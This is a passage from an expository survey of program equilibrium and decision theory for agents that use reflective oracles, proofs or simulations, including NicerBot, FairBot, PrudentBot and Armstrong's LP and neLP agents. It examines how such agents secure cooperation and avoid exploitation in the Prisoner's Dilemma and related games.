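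Both kinds of agent can use the same oracle as before. It answers 0 to the first kind and 1 to the second because they ask about different programs. When both players are copies, the second kind needs no prediction, because C(1) and C(0) already fix both players' actions. The cooperation comes entirely from the decision to vary both actions together, which is the step Hofstadter's critics reject.

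This differs slightly from Hofstadter's superrational rule because C(a) gives both copies the same action, while his rule gives them the same probability and lets them randomise separately. The table compares the results for two copies that make the same query, using the original payoffs.

| Game | Only the agent's action changes | Every copy's action changes | Superrational rule |
|---|---|---|---|
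| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect, for 1 | Cooperate, for 2 | Cooperate, for 2 |
| Chicken | Swerve with probability 2/3, for 2 | Always swerve, for 2 | Swerve with probability 5/6, for 25/12 |
| Players get 1 if their actions differ, otherwise 0 | Each action half the time, for 1/2 | Any probability, for 0 to 1/2 | Each action half the time, for 1/2 |

In the last game, C(1) and C(0) both give a payoff of 0, so the oracle may break the tie with any probability, including one that makes the copies always match and get nothing. C also breaks the condition that inserting the agent's real action gives back the real world, because real copies that randomise sometimes act differently, while copies in C never do. An agent can fix this by comparing probabilities instead of actions. For each s on a finite list, it would work out what happens if every copy swerves with probability s, then choose the best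 s and toss its own coin with that bias.

### Who counts as a copy?

An agent that changes every copy's action needs a rule for finding the copies. The simplest rule counts only programs with identical code as copies, but this is as fragile as Howard's program. If the opponent is E with a comment added to its code, it makes a different query, so each agent holds the other's action fixed and both defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes the same weakness in a similar program called CliqueBot.

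A looser rule could count as a copy any program that behaves the same way as the agent, but this would include too many programs. A program that always cooperates behaves just like an agent that has decided to cooperate with it. If the agent counts that program as a copy and cooperates, it gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. The rule should depend on whether the opponent would have acted differently if the agent had, and matching outputs don't show this. An agent that wrongly counts an unconditional defector as a copy and cooperates gets 0, less than its security level of 1.

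Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies, and that its control drops off sharply as other programs become less similar. They leave open how this would work. In the running game, if switching to cooperation raises the opponent's probability of cooperating by w, the agent loses 1 point and gains 2w, so it has enough control to justify cooperating when w is above 1/2. This agrees with the earlier threshold of a 3/4 chance that the players match, where the opponent cooperates with probability 3/4 if the agent cooperates and 1/4 if it defects. But the calculation doesn't show how to find w from two pieces of code.

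An opponent can also depend on the agent without resembling it. Suppose the opponent asks the oracle whether A is more likely than not to cooperate, then cooperates if the answer is yes and defects if it is no. This opponent is a predictor and not a copy, so C does not change its action. The agent therefore defects and so does the predictor, although the predictor would have cooperated if the agent had.

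One possible repair uses the theorem about fixing answers in advance, which implies that some oracle answers 1 to the agent's query and is right about every other query, including the predictor's. In a world running on that oracle, the predictor cooperates. But the existence of such an oracle doesn't give the agent a usable comparison, because the agent can call only the oracle it actually has, and many other oracles may fit the same description.

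Copies in different roles cause another problem. Suppose the same program plays both sides of the Battle of the Sexes and receives its role as an input. Each copy assumes that the other will go wherever it goes. The copy that prefers boxing would get 2 if both went to boxing and 1 if both went to the ballet, so it chooses boxing. The other copy's payoffs are reversed, so it chooses the ballet. They go to different places and both get 0.

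### Treating the choice as evidence

Evidential decision theory seems not to need a rule about copies. It ranks each action by the payoff the agent expects given that it takes that action, so a copy's action could count just because it tends to match the agent's. Hofstadter's sealed-envelope example relies on this kind of evidence.

With a reflective oracle, however, the agent's own action gives it no evidence about what its copy will do. If the agent knows the oracle's table of answers, it already knows the probability q that its copy cooperates. The two players' calls to the oracle are independent, so q is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects. With the original payoffs, its expected payoff is 2q given that it cooperates and 1 + 2q given that it defects, the same as in the causal comparison. *MIRIx Stanford report*, a record of a May 2015 workshop on reflective oracles, makes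 the general point that the causal and evidential comparisons agree when the players' actions are independent.

The agent's action can become evidence again if the agent is uncertain about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to predict their own actions and can learn about similar agents by doing so.

### Actions that never happen

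Another problem with the evidential comparison is that it works only if both actions have nonzero probability. In the running game, an agent that defects with certainty has probability 0 of cooperating, so its expected payoff given that it cooperates is undefined (0/0).

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that wants only money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent is sure it will take the $5, its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is undefined. If the calculation fills that gap with a low number, the agent takes the $5 and its prediction comes true. Similarly, an agent that is sure it will cooperate in the running game may keep cooperating only because a meaningless number makes defecting look bad.

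The problem remains when the agent uses proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Given enough time, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5. If the agent takes the $5, then "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in logic, because a false condition implies anything. Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to their own provability, turns this circular reasoning into a valid proof.

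One remedy is exploration, where the agent takes every action with at least some small probability ε. Both conditional payoffs are then defined, and the agent can learn to take the $10. But exploration doesn't produce cooperation between copies that explore independently. Suppose both normally defect. When one explores by cooperating, the other still cooperates only with probability ε, so the average payoff is 2ε for cooperating and 1 + 2ε for defecting. If the copies always explored at the same moment and in the same way, the payoff would be 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and both would switch to cooperation.

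Exploration can also mislead an agent about what happens when it takes an action regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. A rare, unpredictable theft might go unpunished, so exploring makes stealing look profitable. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant whose code made it steal regularly.

### Tiny probabilities and what they allow

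We can give every action at least a tiny probability, instead of making agents explore, and ask what happens as that minimum shrinks to zero. The participants in the Stanford workshop used this idea to define an evidential equilibrium, and found that mutual cooperation is one. If mutual defection has a small probability and mutual cooperation has the rest, a player who cooperates expects 2 and a player who defects expects 1, so cooperating is better. This remains true as the probability of mutual defection goes to zero.

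The result depends on how we distribute the tiny probabilities. If the players deviate independently, defecting is better by one point, as before. A commenter on *MIRIx Stanford report* argued that the definition amounts to a much simpler property. The respondent conceded that the definition was probably wrong and offered another, then added that the new one seemed wrong too. Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria*, also finds that joint cooperation is the Pareto optimal result among equilibria that allow players' actions to depend on each other. He recognises that this seems to conflict with ordinary ideas about causation, and tries to justify it by having the players include their own decisions in their causal picture of the situation.

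*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* builds the tiny probabilities into the oracle. Each query compares two conditional probabilities to find which is larger, and the whole table of answers is drawn at random. Any answer about an impossible condition would normally count as correct. The construction rules out many of these answers by accepting only limits of cases where every possible table has some chance of being drawn. The post proves that suitable distributions exist and that an evidential agent using one always takes the $10.

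A comment on the post describes a case that still fails. A first agent can take 0 or pass control to a second agent, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The second may settle for 1/2 because, in the cases leading up to the limit, choosing 1 coincides with the first agent taking 0. In the limit the first agent never takes 0, yet this threat still determines the second agent's choice.

### Oracles with correlated answers

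Drawing a whole table at random also lets different players' answers be correlated, which an ordinary reflective oracle can't do. The Stanford workshop tried this with agents that reason causally. In its version, each agent accounts for correlation among the other players' actions but ignores any link between those actions and its own. In Chicken, for example, the shared coin tells one driver to swerve and the other to go straight. Each driver assumes the other swerves half the time, so going straight seems to yield only 1.5, less than the 2 from swerving, and a driver told to go straight would swerve instead.

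*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* removes this problem by requiring each answer to be correct conditional on the oracle having given it. A driver told to go straight can then infer that the other will swerve, and expects a payoff of 3. A driver told to swerve can infer that the other will go straight, and prefers a payoff of 2 to 0, so both follow the coin. In general, causal agents using this oracle play correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by departing from the advice they receive, given what it reveals about the others.

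Correlation doesn't help these agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if advice to cooperate guaranteed that the opponent would cooperate, an agent would still score one point more by defecting, so the oracle can never correctly give that advice. Two copies also can't share a single query, because an agent's query about its copy would depend on the probabilities of the query's own answer. The construction forbids such queries to avoid paradoxes.

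The correlated version has the mathematical advantage that the average of two of its reflective distributions is always another one, which isn't true of ordinary reflective oracles. *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* shows that the set of these distributions also changes nearly continuously as the game or the players' policies change. The post suggests that this might let players reason about how their policies affect the equilibrium they reach, which a best-response agent never considers.

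Shared answers matter more to an evidential agent. If two exact copies make the same query to a conditional oracle, they consult the same randomly drawn table and get the same answer. Given that one cooperates, the other does too, so the agent expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, which favours cooperating. The agent doesn't need a separate list of copies, but the other player must make the identical query. If near-copies word their queries differently, their answers can be either correlated or independent in the cases leading up to the limit, so the definition allows them to cooperate or to defect.

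## Can an agent secure cooperation by matching its opponent?

The agents in the previous section all choose by comparing the payoffs of their actions. A program can instead use the oracle only to predict its opponent, and then follow a response rule, a function from the opponent's probability of cooperating, q, to its own, p. Such a program doesn't need to recognise copies of itself, because it treats any two opponents alike if they are equally likely to cooperate with it.

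The simplest response rule is to match the opponent, so that p = q. In the running game, a matching program gets 1 − q + 2q = 1 + q, which is never less than its security level of 1 and rises with the opponent's cooperation. The program defects against a constant defector, for a payoff of 1, and cooperates with a constant cooperator, for a payoff of 2.

When two matching programs meet, every shared probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 is consistent. The reflective oracle determines whether they get 2 each, 1 each or something in between, so the matching rule allows cooperation but does not secure it. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview with a researcher who has worked on such programs, includes the remark that plain copying could work if the players had an oracle, but only "depending on the reflective oracle". One remedy is to select a good oracle, as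 *Cooperative Oracles Introduction* suggests, and another is to change the rule until only cooperation is consistent.

### Slightly nicer than the opponent

Jessica Taylor, who wrote the 2015 paper on reflective oracles with Fallenstein and Christiano, proposed such a rule in a comment on Armstrong's post. Her program, NicerBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent:

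p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

It is easier to see what this does by looking at the probabilities of defecting, 1 − p and 1 − q. The rule then becomes

1 − p = (1 − ε)(1 − q),

so NicerBot always defects a little less often than its opponent, unless the opponent never defects. When two NicerBots meet, the same equation holds with p and q exchanged. Substituting one into the other gives

1 − p = (1 − ε)²(1 − p).

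Since (1 − ε)² is less than 1, this is true only if p = 1, so both programs cooperate with certainty under any reflective oracle. For example, if ε is 0.01, no reflective oracle can predict that each cooperates with probability 0.6, because each would then cooperate with probability 0.604. Nor can it predict that both always defect, because each would then cooperate with probability 0.01.

The two programs can have different code and different values of ε. If they use ε₁ and ε₂, the factor (1 − ε)² becomes (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂), which is below 1 as long as either value is positive, so a single NicerBot is enough to secure full cooperation with a plain matching program. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a 2017 forum post by Scott Garrabrant, describes a variant that adds ε to the opponent's probability of cooperating, up to a maximum of 1. It has the same effect because two players can't each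 cooperate more often than the other, so both must cooperate with probability 1.

A version of NicerBot also works without an oracle. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because each simulation has probability ε of cooperating without starting another. Every program above it in the chain then copies that cooperation. With an oracle there is no chain, and ε is needed only to rule out the other consistent predictions. The paper compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

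### NicerBot against other opponents

The table shows what happens when NicerBot uses an oracle to play the running game.

| Opponent | NicerBot's probability of cooperating | NicerBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| NicerBot or a plain matching program | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Constant cooperator | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Constant defector | ε | 1 − ε | 1 + 2ε |
| Best-response agent | ε | 1 − ε | 1 + 2ε |

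Against a constant defector, q = 0 and so p = ε, which puts NicerBot's expected payoff ε below its security level. NicerBot loses the same amount against the best-response agent, which defects in this game whatever its opponent does. If that agent cooperated with certainty, NicerBot would too, and the agent would receive 2 instead of 1 + 2ε, but the agent compares its actions without accounting for this dependence. Whether someone choosing a program would account for it and pick NicerBot is a separate question.

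How often NicerBot is exploited depends on the test. Under one test, a player is exploited if its payoff falls below the security level, which happens when 1 − p + 2q < 1, or p > 2q. For NicerBot, this happens only if the opponent cooperates with probability less than ε/(1 + ε), or about 1% when ε is 0.01. Under a stricter test, a player is exploited if it gets less than its opponent. In the running game, this happens whenever p > q, so every opponent that sometimes defects exploits NicerBot. But the opponent's advantage is only 3(p − q) = 3ε(1 − q), which is never more than 3ε. Oesterheld, in the interview with Filan, uses this kind of measure and notes that tit for tat has the same slight weakness, since a constant defector gains from it only in the first round.

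Against the constant cooperator, NicerBot also scores one point less than the 3 it could have got by exploiting it. Filan finds this a pity. Oesterheld is less sure, because a player who submits a constant cooperator may have a reason for it. For instance, the player may be choosing at random between that program and another that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with constant cooperators. A program that exploits constant cooperators then risks meeting the other program, which would defect against it. Oesterheld agrees that this argument doesn't apply to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

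### How small can ε be?

Two NicerBots cooperate fully for any positive ε, so it might seem best to make ε one in a million and lose a millionth of a point to defectors. But a smaller ε also makes cooperation more fragile. Suppose the opponent is an imperfect copier that cooperates only 99% as often as NicerBot does, so that q = 0.99p. NicerBot's probability of cooperating is then

p = ε / (1 − 0.99(1 − ε)).

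NicerBot's probability of cooperating with this opponent is about 92% when ε is 0.1, 50% when ε is 0.01 and 9% when ε is 0.001. A plain matching program, with ε = 0, would never cooperate with this opponent, because the only solution to p = 0.99p is p = 0. So unconditional cooperation lowers NicerBot's payoff against defectors, but it also protects NicerBot from small faults in otherwise cooperative opponents.

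Errors in a NicerBot's own estimates have a similar effect. If two NicerBots estimate each other's probabilities and each estimate is too low by δ, their probability of cooperating falls short of 1 by about δ/ε. An error of 0.001 can lower that probability by about one percentage point when ε is 0.1, and by about ten when ε is 0.01. Programs avoid this problem if they copy the opponent's probability exactly, using the random threshold described earlier.

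A small ε also makes programs that simulate each other slow to run. Filan puts the average number of simulations at (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 0.01 and nearly a million when ε is one in a million. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could detect the repeated pattern and skip most of the computation.

### Can an agent avoid the loss entirely?

In a comment on *Cooperative Oracles*, a later forum post about bargaining between programs, Garrabrant wrote that the work began as an attempt to improve on NicerBot or prove that nobody could. He and his collaborators wanted an agent that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and is never exploited in expectation, "even by epsilon".

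No agent can do both if its behaviour depends only on its opponent's probability of cooperating. The argument for this is short (it is worked out here and does not come from Garrabrant's comment):

1. Against a constant defector, the agent's payoff is 1 − p. Any positive p takes it below its security level, so an agent that is never exploited must respond to q = 0 with p = 0.
2. Now let the agent play a copy of itself, and suppose the oracle predicts that neither will cooperate. Each copy receives the same prediction that it would receive about a constant defector, so each defects, and the prediction is correct.
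3. By the theorem about fixing answers in advance, which Fallenstein and colleagues proved, some oracle makes this prediction and is right about everything else too. With that oracle, the two copies defect.

Mutual defection is therefore always a fixed point for such an agent, and only the choice of oracle can prevent that outcome. The same is true under the stricter test of exploitation, which also requires that the response to 0 be 0.

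NicerBot avoids this fixed point by cooperating slightly more than its opponent, with the excess set by ε. Any other rule of this kind that guarantees full cooperation with a copy must also be more cooperative than its opponent at every level below 1. If we plot the response p against the opponent's cooperation probability q, two copies have a consistent outcome wherever the graph meets the diagonal p = q, so the graph may meet it only at 1. The graph must therefore start above the diagonal at q = 0, and it can't get below without crossing, because the oracle's random answers fill in any jumps. The excess can be arbitrarily small, but not zero.

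A similar restriction applies at q = 1. Two copies can cooperate fully only if the agent may respond to q = 1 with p = 1. If its response to q = 1 is always the same, it must then also cooperate with a constant cooperator, since both opponents have q = 1 and the agent's response depends only on q. Such an agent therefore can't both reliably take the extra point from constant cooperators and be sure of cooperating with itself.

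### Agents that look at more than a probability

Howard's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, meets both of Garrabrant's conditions. It always cooperates with itself, and no opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate back. The argument above doesn't apply because the program treats a copy and a constant defector differently even if the predictions about them are the same. The argument also need not apply to the agent that changes every copy's action at once. Both agents need a rule for recognising copies, though, which makes their cooperation fragile.

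An agent could instead test how its opponent behaves against other programs. The argument doesn't cover this case either, but such tests may not help much, because an opponent can act exactly like the agent against every test program and still defect against the agent itself.

Proofs offer a more robust way to secure cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code and search for proofs about each other. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It is unexploitable in the paper's sense, meaning it never cooperates when its opponent defects. It also cooperates with itself, even though mutual defection might seem just as consistent.

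Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other. If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate. With a reflective oracle, a prediction of mutual defection can be self-fulfilling. The FairBots can't settle on mutual defection this way, because each defects only if it finds no proof that the other cooperates, and the theorem guarantees that a proof exists.

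This approach works best with programs that are easy to reason about. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* observes, proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, while copying its behaviour requires only running it. FairBot's search also has no time limit, so it isn't strictly a program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) notes that a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length, such as a million characters, still cooperates with itself.

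Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and checks that the opponent would defect against a constant defector. A constant cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

Oesterheld shows that the simulation version of NicerBot cooperates fully with FairBot, but its cooperation with PrudentBot depends on a threshold θ. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ. NicerBot cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, which secures cooperation between two NicerBots but means that it defects against a constant defector with probability 1 − ε. If θ is at most 1 − ε, both programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and NicerBot cooperates only with probability ε.

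### Predictions that include predictions

Garrabrant wanted programs like FairBot and PrudentBot that would work with predictions instead of proofs. In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, he objects that NicerBot isn't a best response to itself, has no obvious extension that works like PrudentBot, and doesn't seem to come from any general decision theory. His alternative gives players more information than a probability.

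Each player receives a string of C's and D's. The first letter is a sample of the opponent's behaviour, which is C with exactly the probability that the opponent cooperates. The second is the first letter of the opponent's string, which is a prediction of the player. The third is the prediction of the opponent within that prediction, and so on. The letters must also be jointly accurate. For example, the probability that the first player's string begins with CC must equal the probability that the second player's string begins with C and the second player cooperates.

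A string may stop at any point, and it may be empty. In the final game a player receives an empty string with probability 0, but its program must still specify what to do with one. This instruction matters because the accuracy requirement alone may allow several outcomes, just as it does for a reflective oracle. Garrabrant uses the players' responses to empty strings to select one, as follows:

1. Choose at random which player goes first, give that player an empty string, and record the letter it outputs.
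2. Give the other player a string containing only that letter, and record its output.
3. Continue alternating between the players. Each time, the string is the whole record so far in reverse order, with the latest letter first.
4. Use the long-run frequencies in the record, averaged over all the ways it could have turned out, as the probabilities of the predictions.

These alternating outputs are only a calculation, and each player makes a single move in the actual game. In the post, players read at most a fixed number of letters, called the depth of the strategy. The post sketches the construction but does not fully prove that the frequencies converge.

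ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates if its string is empty and otherwise copies the string's first letter. Against itself, it first outputs C, the other player copies this, and the record continues CCCC…. The same happens with a constant cooperator. Against a constant defector, ProbabilisticFairBot outputs C at most once, if it goes first, and then copies D every time. A single C in an endless record has a frequency of zero, so ProbabilisticFairBot loses nothing to the defector, whereas NicerBot would lose ε.

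The program's response to an empty string determines which fixed point of the matching rule the players reach. Suppose the program cooperates with probability x when the string is empty and still copies the first letter otherwise. When it plays a copy of itself, the record is all C's with probability x and all D's with probability 1 − x, so each program cooperates with probability x. Every such value of x is a fixed point of the matching rule.

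ProbabilisticPrudentBot follows a longer list of instructions and uses the first one that applies:

1. If the string has at most one letter, defect.
2. If it has two or three letters, cooperate.
3. If it begins with CDC, defect.
4. If it is exactly CCCD or CCCDC, defect.
5. Otherwise, copy the first letter.

The table gives the record for each pairing and the long-run payoffs in the running game.

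| First player | Second player | Record, in order | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbabilisticFairBot | ProbabilisticFairBot | CCCCCC… | 2, 2 |
| ProbabilisticFairBot | Constant cooperator | CCCCCC… | 2, 2 |
| ProbabilisticPrudentBot | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | DDCCCCCC… | 2, 2 |
| ProbabilisticPrudentBot | Constant cooperator | DCCCDCDCDC… | 3, 0 |
| Constant cooperator | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CDCCCDCDCDC… | 0, 3 |

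When ProbabilisticPrudentBot plays itself, the first two strings have at most one letter, so both players output D. The next two strings have two and three letters, so both output C. Only the last instruction applies to the fifth string, CCDD, and from then on each player copies a C.

If ProbabilisticPrudentBot goes first against a constant cooperator, it outputs D, then outputs C when its string has two letters. Its third string is CCCD, so it defects again. The cooperator still outputs C, so the next string begins with CDC, which means the opponent cooperated both before and after ProbabilisticPrudentBot defected. ProbabilisticPrudentBot therefore keeps defecting. If the cooperator goes first, CCCDC triggers the same sequence one step later.

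With long strings, ProbabilisticPrudentBot has at least two consistent outcomes against a constant cooperator. If its string is all C's, it copies a C and both players cooperate. If its string alternates between C and D, it defects every time and the cooperator gets nothing. The early defections in its instructions for short strings move the calculation from the first outcome to the second.

Both programs are unexploitable, meaning they never cooperate with a higher probability than their opponent. This doesn't contradict the argument about reflective oracles, because on nonempty strings ProbabilisticFairBot is just the matching rule, and an ordinary reflective oracle could still correctly predict mutual defection. The strings prevent this because the procedure that generates them keeps only one of the accurate outcomes. Garrabrant lists connecting the strings to reflective oracles as future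 work.

ProbabilisticFairBot also lacks NicerBot's tolerance for imperfect opponents. Suppose the opponent copies the first letter but, one time in a million, defects instead. At the first defection, ProbabilisticFairBot copies the D, the opponent copies it back, and neither cooperates again, so the long-run frequency of cooperation is zero. NicerBot with ε = 0.01 would still cooperate more than 99.9% of the time against an opponent whose probability of cooperating is 0.999999 times its own. Garrabrant notes that small changes in strategy can cause such jumps in outcomes in his framework, and that it is therefore unclear whether every game played with these strings has a Nash equilibrium.

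### Who supplies the predictions?

A commenter on *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* pointed out that no program can work out the result for every pair of players, even if each player reads only finitely many letters. Take a player that cooperates if a particular computer program halts in fewer steps than the player's string has letters. If the program halts, the player needs to read only finitely many letters to know that the string is long enough, and if it never halts, the player always defects and doesn't need to read any, so the strategy has finite depth either way. But when the string is long enough, the player cooperates exactly if the program halts, so calculating its long-run behaviour would solve the halting problem. The commenter expected the calculation to be possible when the players' depths have provable limits.

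The same commenter doubted that real agents could use the framework. Nobody would give them accurate strings, so they would have to make the predictions themselves by working out both players' long-run behaviour. They would also have to watch for opponents that act like ProbabilisticFairBot on every finite string but defect on an infinite one. Such an opponent would cooperate in the calculation but defect in the actual game.

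To rule this out, each agent would need a proof that the other follows the framework and has limited depth. Two agents that each wait for such a proof would, like two proof-based FairBots, need Löb's theorem to get started. The commenter concluded that agents able to use the theorem this way might as well use it to cooperate directly, without the strings.

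## Can agents be programmed to seek outcomes better for both?

The matching programs respond only to how the opponent plays, not to payoffs. Stuart Armstrong's 2015 agents compare payoffs and look for changes that would help both players, whereas the best-response agents of Fallenstein and colleagues look for changes that help themselves.

Armstrong assumes that players have no shared source of randomness and that they learn about each other only by asking the oracle how likely each action is, so they can't check whether they are copies of each other. He presents most of his payoffs in figures, so the numbers here come from his text where it gives them and are otherwise examples that fit his descriptions.

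### Making bad predictions false

Armstrong calls his basic agent LP, for "locally Pareto". It does the following:

1. Ask the oracle for its own probability of cooperating, p, and the opponent's, q, each to within a small error δ.
2. Check whether some small joint change in p and q would raise both players' payoffs, whatever the true values are within that error.
3. If so, take the action that the change calls for with a small probability ε, and otherwise act with the predicted probability p.
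4. If not, simply act with the predicted probability p.

In the running game, the joint change is for both players to cooperate a little more, which is possible whenever p and q are both below 1.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the oracle predicts that two LPs each cooperate with probability 0.6. Both could gain from more cooperation, so each cooperates with probability 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.604, and the prediction is wrong. Every prediction that leaves both players room to cooperate more fails in the same way. A prediction can be a fixed point only if no joint improvement is possible, which in this game means that at least one player cooperates with certainty. Some reflective oracle always exists, so two LPs must end up at one of these outcomes. The shift of size ε serves only to make the other predictions false, and the LPs never make it at these outcomes.

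This works only if ε is much larger than δ, because a shift smaller than the measurement error could go unnoticed. The shift is ε(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 1. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.00001, the shift drops below δ once p exceeds 0.999. LP therefore guarantees that one player cooperates with probability at least about 1 − δ/ε, which is slightly weaker than the accuracy of δ that Armstrong states.

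Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee for an individual player. Two LPs might both cooperate and get 2 each, but the oracle could also predict that one always cooperates and gets 0 while the other always defects and gets 3. Neither LP would change its behaviour, because any change would lower the defector's payoff. Against a player that always cooperates, LP may cooperate with any probability, for a payoff between 2 and 3.

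LP does worst against a constant defector. Even with q fixed at 0, LP calculates that both players would gain if both cooperated more, so it shifts towards cooperation. The only stable prediction is that LP cooperates with probability close to 1, which gives LP about 0, below its security level of 1, and the defector about 3. This happens because step 2 checks whether the joint change would help both players, but the program never checks whether the opponent would go along with it.

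### Refusing to go below the security level

Armstrong's next agent, neLP, is a non-exploitable version of LP. Before looking for joint improvements, it checks whether its predicted payoff is certainly below its security level. If so, it plays the strategy that guarantees that level, which in the running example means defecting.

If neLP is predicted to cooperate with probability 0.3 against a constant defector, its predicted payoff is 0.7, so it defects and the prediction is false. If it is predicted never to cooperate, its predicted payoff is exactly 1, so the new clause doesn't apply. In that case neLP looks for a joint improvement, finds one and cooperates with probability 0.01, which makes this prediction false too.

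The stable prediction lies between these, at a probability of about δ. There, the oracle's random answers only sometimes put neLP's estimated payoff certainly below 1. neLP usually defects, but about δ/ε of the time, or one time in a thousand with the numbers above, it reaches the joint-improvement step and cooperates with probability ε. It therefore cooperates about once in 100,000 games and loses about 0.00001, while NicerBot with the same ε would lose 0.01.

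As with NicerBot, neLP's loss can't shrink to zero, because two copies could otherwise get stuck at mutual defection. neLP's advantage is that its loss depends on how accurately it can measure probabilities, not on ε.

When two neLPs meet, the security clause can't keep them in mutual defection. Their payoffs are 1 − p + 2q and 1 − q + 2p, which add up to 2 + p + q, so they can't both be below 1. Whatever the true probabilities are, at least one player therefore passes the security check and looks for a joint improvement. If an improvement exists, that player shifts towards cooperation and the prediction fails.

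The stable outcomes are Pareto optimal and give each player at least 1. In each, one player cooperates with certainty and the other cooperates with probability at least 1/2. The payoffs range from (1, 2.5) through (2, 2) to (2.5, 1). neLP reaches a Pareto optimal outcome with its copy and loses almost nothing against defectors, but the oracle still determines how the players share the gains.

### Asking for more

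neLP could try to improve its share by insisting on a payoff of at least 2 instead of 1. This works against LP, which gives way, and against a constant cooperator, which gives it at least 2 anyway. But when two agents with this higher minimum meet, the oracle can predict mutual defection. Each then expects 1, which is below its minimum, so each defects and the prediction is true. Mutual cooperation is also a fixed point, but the agents no longer guarantee it.

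Armstrong gets better results by replacing the minimum payoff with an allowable region, a set of outcomes the agent will accept. (Scott Garrabrant later called this a fair set.) The agent defects if the prediction is certainly outside its region, and otherwise looks for joint improvements as before. Armstrong describes a moderate "green" agent and a greedier "yellow" one. Suppose green accepts an outcome if its gain over mutual defection is at least a quarter of its opponent's gain, while yellow demands at least twice its opponent's gain. In the running game, green then accepts p ≤ 1.5q and yellow accepts p ≤ 0.8q, where p is the agent's own probability of cooperating.

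Two green agents have a large overlap. If one cooperates with certainty, the other must cooperate with probability at least 2/3, and vice versa. Their possible payoffs therefore run from 1.33 and 2.33, through 2 each, to 2.33 and 1.33. Green can also cooperate with yellow, in which case green cooperates with certainty and yellow with a probability between 2/3 and 0.8. Green then gets between 1.33 and 1.6, and yellow gets between 2.2 and 2.33.

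Mutual defection is the only outcome that two yellow agents both accept, because anywhere else each would have to cooperate less than the other. Their joint-improvement steps push them slightly away from it, but each soon finds the result unacceptable and defects, so they cooperate only with a probability on the order of δ. The yellow agent is worse than the agent with a minimum of 2, because no choice of oracle lets two yellow agents cooperate more than this.

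The table gives each agent's own payoff in the running game, ignoring the small errors. A range means that the result depends on the oracle.

| Agent | Against a copy | Against yellow | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1.6 | 2 to 3 | 0 |
| neLP | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 1.6 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Green | 1.33 to 2.33 | 1.33 to 1.6 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
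| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 2.2 to 3 | 1 |

Armstrong concludes that making an agent do better against some opponents generally makes it do worse against others. In these examples, yellow gets the most from opponents that give way and the least from its copy. A commenter on his post points out that NicerBot belongs to the same family. Its region contains the outcomes where it gains at least as much as its opponent. This is the greediest such region that still lets two copies cooperate, and full cooperation is their only stable outcome.

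### What happens when demands don't overlap?

Two yellow agents fall back on mutual defection even though both would prefer many other outcomes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a similar failure between programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two people are choosing among three time slots for a meeting. The first slot gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If they choose different slots, they don't meet and both get 0. Each might insist on their favourite slot, expecting the other to give way, and then neither gets anything.

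The proposed programs first work out what would happen by default. If that outcome is inefficient, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both players. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Otherwise, the programs play the default. As with Armstrong's regions, a player can accept several outcomes without guessing which one the opponent wants.

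Unlike Armstrong's regions, the sets can also depend on the other player's program. A player can therefore demand a lot from opponents that will agree to it and offer a fallback only to the rest. If the player always offered the fallback, the shared rule might choose it even when the opponent would have accepted an outcome better for the player.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, players lose nothing by adding fallbacks that guarantee each of them at least their lowest payoff among the Pareto optimal outcomes. The main assumption is that opponents won't respond to a fallback by making the player who added it worse off. In the scheduling example, the fallbacks guarantee each person a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

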